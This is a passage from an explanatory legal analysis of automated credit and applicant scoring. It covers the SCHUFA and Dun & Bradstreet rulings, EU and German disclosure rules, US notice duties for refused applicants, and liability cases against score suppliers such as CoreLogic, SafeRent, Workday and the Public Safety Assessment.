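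The courts disagreed most clearly about who could find out what the bank had done. The Bayreuth judges noted that the bureau had contracts with the banks and could have asked them. According to OLG Nürnberg, the bureau had no more insight into its customers' procedures than the claimant did. That may describe how bureaus operate today, but a bureau can write a duty to report into its contracts, which a rejected applicant cannot do.

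Other courts had gone further in the applicant's favour. The regional court in Leipzig had held in 2024 that an abstract risk of strong reliance was enough. The Nuremberg judges objected that no bureau could rule out such a risk, so the CJEU's condition would mean very little. An appellant before Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), similarly asked whether it was really enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision.

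### The presumption of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), ruled on the question in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores, and the appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria.

The BGH kept the burden of proof on the applicant but made it much lighter. As dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* reports, an applicant has to show two things:

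- SCHUFA sent a score about her to a company.
- Close in time to this, the company made a decision that was unfavourable to her, such as refusing a loan.

If she can show both, the court presumes the score was decisive. If SCHUFA disputes these facts, she has to prove them, but she does not have to prove anything about the bank's internal procedure. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* mentions a refused tenancy as another example. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the written judgments name six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

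Suppose the applicant with 677 points asks her bank for a loan on a Monday. SCHUFA sends the bank her score that day, and the bank refuses her on Wednesday. She can request a copy of her data from SCHUFA, which shows the recipient, the date and the score. With that copy and the bank's refusal letter, she can rely on the presumption.

SCHUFA can still "shake" the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), a German article for people in debt. In German civil procedure, this usually takes less than proving the opposite. SCHUFA only has to establish facts that make another explanation a serious possibility, and the applicant then has to prove her case in full. SCHUFA might show that her income could not cover the instalments, or that the bank had other grounds sufficient for a refusal. An employee's signature on the letter would probably not be enough, because an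 employee can also follow the score in almost every case.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule", with the score as the lightning and the refusal as the thunder. She writes that the burden of proof is reversed. That is a slight overstatement if SCHUFA only has to cast doubt on the presumption, but she is right that applicants no longer need internal documents from the bank.

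The comparison with thunder also makes the causal link look more certain than it is. If a bank requests a score for every applicant, every refusal follows a score. Suppose it refuses 300 applicants, 200 of them because they earn too little to qualify whatever their score. All 300 can rely on the presumption, and although it is wrong for those 200, it stands unless SCHUFA presents evidence against it. The better justification for the presumption is that SCHUFA can ask its customers why they refused someone, while the applicant may get only a form letter.

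The presumption would have changed the result in only some of the earlier cases. The woman in Bayreuth could rely on it, since banks refused her after receiving scores. The man in Nuremberg could not rely on it for the property loan, because the bureau had sent no score, and neither could the claimant in Munich, who had identified no specific refusal. But the Nuremberg bureau had also reported a "very critical risk" to three lenders in July 2022. If one of them turned the man down soon afterwards, he would now have a much better case.

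### Why the cases went back to Dresden

The BGH set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA. The Dresden judges had ordered further disclosure without establishing whether any of the scores had been decisive for a contract. They must now check this for each score, and SCHUFA can respond to the presumption. According to Rijo, the claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the BGH considered too vague.

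The BGH also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The OLG München had already argued that a bank can't rely on a number it never receives. If the right depends on someone else's decision, a consumer may be entitled to an explanation of a score she has never seen but not of the base score SCHUFA sent her.

SCHUFA welcomed the outcome, and consumers gained an easier way to prove their claims. Hubrig objects that they get the explanation too late. Somebody who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't demand to know how SCHUFA weights her data until a bank has refused her. This delay comes less from the BGH's presumption than from tying the explanation to an automated decision. The GDPR requires the explanation "at least in those cases", so it does not stop lawmakers from going further.

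The BGH had to apply the existing law, but Germany has passed a new one, due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the new law obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not a score has had negative consequences. Hubrig expects little change, because she reads the law as keeping the requirement that the score be decisive. The two accounts conflict over consumers who have never been refused, so the courts may well have to settle that question next.

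### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would replace the wording about a right with a rule that significant decisions may rest solely on automated processing in just the three situations that are now exceptions. This is close to how the CJEU already reads the article. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. The German judgments of October 2026 still rest on the existing text.

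The proposal's main change is that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then defend automated loan decisions more easily, because it would not have to show that manual review was impractical.

It is less clear that credit bureaus would benefit. LG Bayreuth rejected the contract exception because the applicant had no contract with the bureau. The English text of the GDPR refers to a contract with "a data controller", which a bureau could read as including the bank, but the proposal does not settle whether that reading is correct. It also does not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision.

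## What credit bureaus and lenders owe a refused applicant

A refused applicant usually needs information from both the credit bureau and the lender, because the bureau often doesn't know why the lender turned her down, and the lender knows its own cut-off but may not know how the bureau calculated her score. EU law gives her claims against both, though she has to pursue most of them herself. Under US federal law, the lender has to give her its main reasons for the refusal, but she has no general right to have a person reconsider it.

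### The data copy

Anyone in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to answer, and the first copy is free. SCHUFA's copy shows where the data came from and who received it in the past twelve months, according to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*. An applicant can use it to find a wrong entry and demand a correction. In a survey by the comparison site Verivox in early 2026, 55.6 percent of Germans said they had never looked up their score.

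Applicants can't tell from reading the copy of their data whether it is complete. In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to train models and calculate historical scores. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, people who asked for their data learned nothing about the archive. SCHUFA argued that it needed the records to develop its scoring scientifically. In October it announced that it would also cover them when answering requests for data.

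The copy also leaves out how the data produced the score. The GDPR gives the applicant a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but she can claim it from the bureau only if the lender drew strongly on the score.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the leading case on this right, an Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment. She had failed an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. Telling her the score therefore did little to explain the refusal.

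An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce the decision, it was unclear what the bureau had to hand over, so the enforcement court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. It ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

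The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). A general leaflet about credit scoring is therefore not enough. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, stresses that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

The Court also held that a complex formula is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. Both may be accurate, but an ordinary applicant can't do much with them. Suppose a bureau estimates the risk of default as

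1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = −3.5 − 0.1 × (years with a bank account) + 0.5 × (recent enquiries).

An applicant with a two-year-old account and three recent enquiries has a *z* of −2.2 and an estimated risk of about 10 percent. Few people could work that out from the formula. It would help her more to learn that with one enquiry instead of three, her estimated risk would have been about 4 percent. The CJEU suggested that companies explain results this way, by describing how different data would have changed them.

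The explanation given to a refused applicant has to concern her own case, because the same change can have very different effects on different people. For somebody whose account is 30 years old, going from three enquiries to one reduces the estimated risk only from about 0.7 to 0.2 percent. Telling applicants that "enquiries affect your score" would be true, but it would hide that enquiries matter a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

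A bureau can usually explain only how the score would have changed. If it doesn't know the lender's cut-off, it can't tell the applicant whether 4 percent would have got her the contract.

### Who decides what stays secret

A bureau can't withhold information from an applicant simply by calling its model a trade secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs any legitimate interest the bureau has in keeping its model from competitors against the applicant's interests and decides how much she may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning that the judges can examine the information without showing it to the applicant. The CJEU also found that an Austrian rule generally excluding access if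 it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

This is a real improvement for applicants, but they are still at a disadvantage. CK would have to argue that she needs information she has never seen, while the company opposing her knows exactly what it contains. Arguing the case also takes time, and few people will go to court over a €10-a-month phone contract.

### What SCHUFA's letters lacked

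The BGH applied these principles to SCHUFA in October 2026. The letters that SCHUFA sent the four claimants in 2023 were not short of numbers. Rijo describes a table with the date, name and value of each score sent to a company in the past year, a rating level, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included:

- personal details, including gender, birth date and how many addresses the person has given to companies
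- missed payments
- recent credit activity, such as applying for a credit card
- how much credit the person uses
- how long their credit history is
- in some cases, where they live

According to Reuters, the BGH found that SCHUFA had not transparently explained in these letters how it calculated the scores. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The letters contained ratings but no weights, so a claimant with a poor rating for recent credit activity and a good one for credit history couldn't tell which had counted for more.

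This does not mean people must be able to recalculate their scores. ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch* reports that the Dresden appeal court had required only that they be able to check a score for plausibility and errors. If the court now finds that the scores were decisive, the 2023 letters will not be enough.

The BGH also rejected SCHUFA's general argument that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm, although in 2014 the court had allowed SCHUFA to keep its weighting secret. SCHUFA can still claim that a particular piece of information is a trade secret, but an authority or court then has to examine it. The general argument was weak anyway, because a competitor can't rebuild a model just from learning that payment defaults counted about three times as much as recent enquiries. Secrecy would be even harder to defend for SCHUFA's new score, because SCHUFA has since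 published the points for it. The argument still matters for the old scores, which some companies may use until the end of 2028.

The 2023 letters also gave each claimant's base score as a percentage "out of a theoretically possible 100%". According to the Berliner Zeitung, the Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the data behind that score. The BGH doubts whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, so a refused applicant should ask about the score SCHUFA sent to the bank, even if she knows only her base score.

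Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, says in the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that the judgment gives consumers no reason to celebrate. He objects that people have to show a significant disadvantage before they can enforce their right to information, and he thinks this gradually weakens the right. Anyone can use the data copy to look for false entries before applying for a loan, which answers part of his objection. But a person who suspects that SCHUFA gives a correct entry far too much weight may have to wait for a refusal.

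### Germany's new scoring law

The rules on this are changing again. The German government included a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in its draft law to implement the EU's new consumer credit directive. In February, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the section's aim of providing legal certainty after the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, but thought the draft failed to achieve it. Bitkom objected in particular to a ban on using address data, which allowed no exceptions.

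Such a ban would clearly stop a bureau from giving somebody a lower score because of her neighbourhood. Its effect is less clear for the applicant who lost 63 points by moving house. SCHUFA could argue that it scored how long she had lived at her address, not where it was. She could reply that SCHUFA can't calculate how long she has lived there without storing the address.

ZDFheute summarises what bureaus must disclose on request from 20 November 2026:

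- all the scores they calculated in the past twelve months
- the data they used for those scores
- the criteria that influence the score most

If this covers every calculated score, it should include the base score, even if no bank ever received it. But after a refusal, the BGH requires more than a list of the most influential criteria, since such a list need not show how the criteria compare with each other. SCHUFA says its new scoring system goes further than the new transparency rules and that it will adapt the old scores to those rules.

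This difference may also partly explain why Reuters and the lawyer Beata Hubrig disagree over whether the new law still requires an applicant to have been refused. ZDFheute mentions only a request, which supports Reuters' reading for this list. Hubrig could still be right about the fuller explanation under the GDPR, where the score has to be decisive.

### What the lender has to do

EU Directive 2023/2225 gives the applicant rights against the lender. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess her creditworthiness, Article 18 entitles her to human intervention. She can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give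 her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

Article 18 applies if the assessment involves automated processing, while Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on it. A bank that has an employee check every file may fall outside Article 22, but it still has to offer human intervention under Article 18. The applicant also doesn't have to prove how strongly the bank relied on the score, a question German courts have argued about for years.

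When a lender refuses an applicant, it must tell her without undue delay. Where relevant, it must also tell her that the assessment used automated processing, that she can have a person assess her application, and how she can contest the decision. If it refused her because of a search in a credit database, it must tell her the result of the search, free of charge, along with details of the database and the categories of data it considered.

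Article 18 gives a refused applicant no right to the loan. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment shows that she is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer can't approve her out of sympathy. The lender also reviews its own decision, and the review is worth little if the employee just repeats the score.

Some applicants get an offer, but on worse terms. For them, Germany's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) adds section 491a(5) to the Civil Code, which requires a lender to tell a borrower clearly if it used automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer. If a bank personalises a loan offer at 9 percent in this way, it must tell the borrower that it did so, but this provision doesn't require it to tell her that her neighbour would have paid 6 percent.

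Lenders still have their own duties under the GDPR when they buy a score from a bureau. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* advises them to tell consumers how scores influence lending decisions and to provide genuine human intervention.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner enforced duties of this kind by fining a financial company €492,000. Its system had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked for reasons. The failure was the lender's, so even a full explanation from a credit bureau would not have remedied it. The fine went to the state, and customers who wanted compensation would have had to claim it separately.

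Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill some of the remaining gaps. The Act classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An applicant significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender owes this explanation even if another company built the system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it should add little for ordinary consumer loans. It could matter more for mortgages, which Directive 2023/2225 excludes.

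### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. If she requests them, it has another 30 days to answer. These duties apply whether a person or a computer made the decision, so she doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive.

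The reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant must be specific, and they must be the main ones. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just say "you did not reach our minimum score" or "you did not meet our internal standards". According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that used a scoring system must choose its reasons from the factors the system scored, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can be enough, even if the applicant does not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

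With many factors, the lender needs a way to pick the main reasons. The commentary accepts two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just reached the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. The factors where she falls furthest behind become the reasons. The two methods can produce different answers, as in this invented example:

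| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 20 | 60 | 50 |

Suppose a refused applicant scores 40 points lower for her credit card and 30 lower for her address than people who barely passed. Against all applicants, she scores 30 points lower for her card and 45 lower for her address. A lender that uses only two factors would probably name both. If it uses twenty, the choice of comparison group can determine which of the two she learns about, even though her data and the model stay the same.

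The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view in circular 2022-03 that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague explanation by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. If a lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, it can't lawfully use the model for that decision. Many lenders use a sample form that lists common reasons, but under circular 2023-03 they can't just tick the closest one. If the model refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient income" would probably not be accurate enough.

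These circulars are CFPB guidance on existing law. If the agency withdrew them, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. Without the guidance, though, a lender might find it easier to argue about what counts as specific for a complex model. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt mainly with other matters, such as whether a lender can be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately affects one group, and did not propose changes to the rules on notifying refused applicants.

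### What an American credit bureau owes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender refuses someone based "in whole or in part" on a report from a credit bureau. This threshold is much lower than the CJEU's, since even a minor contribution is enough. The lender must give the applicant:

- the name and contact details of the bureau
- the score it used, the range of possible scores, and the main factors that lowered hers
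- a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain the reasons for it
- notice that she can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute errors in it

A German court would find it hard to accept the third item from SCHUFA if a bank had refused everyone with a low score. The American rule avoids the question of who really decided by requiring the lender to explain every refusal.

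The factors that lowered a refused applicant's score may not be the reasons the lender refused her. Recent enquiries might have lowered her score the most, while the lender refused her because her income was too low. So the lender can't satisfy Regulation B just by copying the bureau's list of those factors.

After a refusal, the bureau's main duty is to investigate any entry the applicant disputes. It must do this free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify, but it does not have to reconsider how much weight a correct entry deserves. The lender does not have to reopen the application after a correction, so the applicant may have to apply again.

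The Act also generally requires a lender to send an applicant a notice if it uses a credit report to offer her materially less favourable terms than many of its other customers get. Many lenders instead use an exception that lets them give every applicant her score and some information about it.

### The same refusal in both countries

Suppose the applicant with 677 points asks her German bank for a loan of €8,000 in December 2026. She has a steady income and €40,000 in savings. The bank's system refuses everyone below 700. She would have scored 740 if she hadn't recently moved.

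The bank must tell the applicant that it has refused her, that it used automated processing, and that she has a right to human intervention. She sends proof of her savings and asks for a review. An employee can then override the cut-off if all the information together shows that she is likely to repay. If she asks, the bank must also explain its assessment, and the explanation should include the role of the score.

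She writes to SCHUFA as well. Her data copy shows that the bank received her score two days before it refused her, so a court would presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA has to explain that she received no points for her new address and would have had 63 more if she had stayed at the old one. The two answers together show her that she was refused the loan because she moved, which nobody had to tell her until she asked.

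Suppose she lives in the United States, and a lender there uses the same points and cut-off. Within 30 days, the lender has to send her a notice with its main reasons or an offer to provide them. The reasons should include "length of residence". She also receives her score, the main factors behind it, the range of possible scores and the name of the bureau. If her state has no further rules, she may get no other explanation.

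If the bureau has recorded the wrong date for her move, she can dispute the entry, have it corrected and apply again with 740 points. If the date is right, the bureau has nothing to correct. She can still send the lender proof of her savings and ask it to reconsider, but neither Act requires anyone there to read what she sends.

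## When the supplier of a score is liable for the decision

An applicant who is unlawfully refused can usually sue the bank, landlord or employer for compensation. If the fault lies in the score, suing the score provider could achieve more, because the same software may screen applicants for thousands of companies. Score providers generally respond that they only supply information and that their customers decide. US courts have treated this defence inconsistently in cases about tenants, job applicants and bail.

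To get around the defence, a plaintiff can argue that the score provider:

- broke a duty of its own under a statute, such as the duty to show people their files
- acted as the agent of the score user, which had handed over part of the job of deciding
- caused discrimination, even though somebody else issued the refusal
- supplied a defective product

### Mikhail Arroyo's rental application

The cases closest to credit scoring concern tenant screening. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, a criminal record search product from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The leasing staff saw only that the software had found a record. According to the trial judgment, *Connecticut Fair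 Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), they sent Arroyo to the screening company for Mikhail's report without telling her why his application had failed.

The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo learned this in December and had got rid of the charge by the following April. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, about fourteen months after refusing him.

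Arroyo and a local housing organisation sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act. They argued that refusing people because of criminal records disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic applicants. US law calls this disparate impact, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. The trial judge held that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord made the decision.

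On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the appeal in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. It rejected the trial judge's reasoning but reached the same result. The court held that a screening firm can be liable under the Act, which exempts no type of company. But Arroyo had to prove that CoreLogic proximately caused the refusal. That requires a direct relation between the company's conduct and the harm, and it is not enough that the company could foresee the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* had urged the court to set the trial judgment aside.

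The appeal judges found no direct relation because WinnResidential had made so many of the choices. A landlord that uses CrimSAFE decides which kinds of offence matter and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The landlord also decides who sees the full record, what message accompanies the result, and whether to refuse the applicant.

Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased executive to fire someone. The court said this theory applies only when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else's discrimination. Here, the disputed criteria came from the landlord, and CoreLogic had supplied accurate information.

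Probably no one assessed Mikhail's record before refusing him. WinnResidential, the landlord, said it had not known "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. But CrimSAFE shows every user the full record by default, and WinnResidential had chosen to hide it from leasing staff because it feared that their commissions would influence them. The court therefore had good reason to blame the landlord for the lack of review. Its reasoning is less persuasive for a credit score, because a lender normally chooses only the cut-off, while the bureau chooses what counts towards the score.

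Arroyo also claimed that CoreLogic had broken its own duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires screening companies to give people their files on request. CoreLogic had told her that she needed a power of attorney from her son Mikhail, who was incapable of granting one. The trial judge awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages, but the appeal court reversed this because Arroyo, his court-appointed conservator, had never sent a copy of her conservatorship certificate with a visible seal. Such a claim does not depend on who made the decision, but it could only have got Arroyo the file, not the flat.

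### SafeRent

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions later became SafeRent Solutions, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that has sued it under both names. Six days after winning the Connecticut trial in July 2023, the company lost an early ruling in a similar case in Massachusetts.

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas held housing vouchers, which cover part of a low-income tenant's rent. They sued after landlords refused them on the basis of a SafeRent score. They alleged that the score did not account for vouchers, even though a voucher makes a tenant more likely to pay. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) supported their legal argument in a statement to the court. It cited their allegation that Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to have low credit scores and to use vouchers.

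According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent argued that it scored applicants and left the decision to the landlord. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts still allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to proceed. The judge found it sufficient at this stage that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. She had to assume the allegation was true, and SafeRent could have disputed it at trial.

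SafeRent settled before trial for $2.2 million (Insurance Journal, *Suit Claiming Racial, Income Bias in Rental Algorithm Settled for $2.2 Million*, 2024), and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. Among other restrictions, SafeRent may no longer include its score in reports on applicants who use vouchers. That restriction probably helps future applicants more than the money does, and a claim against one landlord could not have achieved it. But the settlement does not establish that SafeRent broke the law, and other screening companies can now cite the Second Circuit's later judgment in their defence.

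### Workday as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in favour of holding such suppliers liable. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

Mobley could sue Workday because US laws against job discrimination cover an employer and "any agent" of the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her view that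 the software was not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The company that sold the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and applied it.

In American common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. To show that Workday was the employers' agent, Mobley therefore has to prove that they controlled it. That makes it awkward for him to argue that employers had little influence on the screening, which would help show that Workday took part in the decisions.

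Chang tries to resolve this by separating the right to control an agent from the use of that right. An employer can switch off a feature, override a result or cancel the contract, and Chang considers this sufficient even if the employer never does so. The argument works, but it makes control very easy to prove, since the buyer of a spreadsheet can also stop using it. Workday differs because employers allegedly handed over the screening itself, so the case depends mostly on whether they did.

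A supplier's liability is harder to establish when its software only recommends candidates. HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, makes recommendations that recruiters review. Chang would still treat the company as an agent if recruiters almost never override those recommendations. But a low override rate is weak evidence, as with VioGén. Chang also suggests checking whether everyone below a certain score misses out on an interview. This gives better evidence, especially if people just above that score are often invited.

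Eightfold AI's software also recommends candidates to recruiters. Applicants who sued the company in January 2026 avoided the agency question by relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined "agent" to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer, even through an automated system. Workday could therefore face claims in California even if the federal theory fails.

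In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group for the age discrimination claims in Mobley's case, and more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify further classes, which could include millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to dissolve the existing group. HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. Lin plans to hear arguments on certification in March 2027.

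Workday's main argument against the classes is that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions. The plaintiffs respond that Workday used the same screening architecture for all customers, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If they are right, a single trial could establish whether the tools disadvantage older or Black applicants. It is less clear that the trial could establish how much thousands of employers relied on the tools. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has yet decided whether they do.

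### The Public Safety Assessment as a product

On 5 April 2017 New Jersey police arrested Jules Black, who had a previous felony conviction, for possessing a firearm. A court released him the next day, allegedly because of a low score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Three days later, he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out risk indicators for firearm possession and sex crimes.

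Under New Jersey product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. But in June 2019, in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed a product liability claim over the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score. The court held that the PSA was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because it consisted of information and recommendations, which the First Amendment protects as speech.

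The judge added that Rodgers had not plausibly shown causation either. A New Jersey judge must consider much more than the PSA and can reject its recommendation. In his view, this discretion is an obstacle to proximate cause "in every case".

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), agreeing that the PSA was not a product. It did not rule on causation, and its opinion is not binding precedent. Northpointe and credit bureaus sell their scores, so part of the reasoning would not protect them, but they could still argue that a formula is nothing like a physical object.

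That argument is weaker in the EU. A 2024 directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone who is refused a loan can't use it to claim compensation for the refusal.

### When the score user could have decided otherwise

In all four cases, the user of the score could legally have ignored it. The New Jersey court treated this as a near-complete defence on causation, without any evidence of how often judges depart from the PSA. The Second Circuit had a full trial record and relied on choices that WinnResidential had actually made. In the SafeRent and Workday cases, the judges accepted that a customer might rely on the software so heavily that the customer's freedom to decide otherwise would not protect the supplier.

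The outcomes differ partly because the cases were decided at different stages. Louis and Mobley only had to make plausible allegations, while Arroyo had to prove her case. But the stage can't explain everything, because the Rodgers claim also failed before the court heard any evidence. A bail judge also has a statutory duty to consider other information, and a landlord or recruiter may have no such duty. That duty makes it more reasonable to presume that the judge made the decision, but it doesn't prove that he did.

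US judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings. If the New Jersey reasoning means that a judge's discretion also shields the tool's developer in every case, a victim's family may be unable to sue anyone for the release itself, even if the tool was badly designed and the judge followed it without thinking.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants because of a credit score that penalises moving house, and members of one ethnic group move more often. The bureau would argue, under the Second Circuit's approach, that the lender still has to take a further step to refuse someone. The applicant could reply that the bureau, unlike CoreLogic, chose the criterion that disadvantaged her. The CoreLogic judgment does not settle this, because it concerned criteria the landlord had chosen.

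The Equal Credit Opportunity Act raises a similar question. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, and a credit bureau would deny that it does.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers in advance, so those duties don't depend on who made a particular decision. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. In credit scoring, the provider is usually the company that supplies the score, and the deployer is usually the company that uses it.

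Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of a credit-scoring system will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, test its accuracy, document how it works and write instructions for its use. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant. A lender must also assess in advance how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

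A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A bank might therefore take on the provider's duties if it retrains a purchased model on its own customers' data, but probably not if it only changes the cut-off score.

The division is less clear when a bureau runs the model and sends the bank only a number. The bureau may then be both provider and deployer, and the bank could argue that it uses a report rather than an AI system. A simple points table may not count as AI under the Act.

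Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The applicant gets none of this money, and the Act gives her no claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant can still seek compensation under national law or the GDPR. If the bureau's score counts as the decision, as SCHUFA's can, she can also seek it from the bureau.

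### The moral crumple zone

In her 2019 essay *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

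One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators for failing to notice that a valve was stuck open. But the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed.

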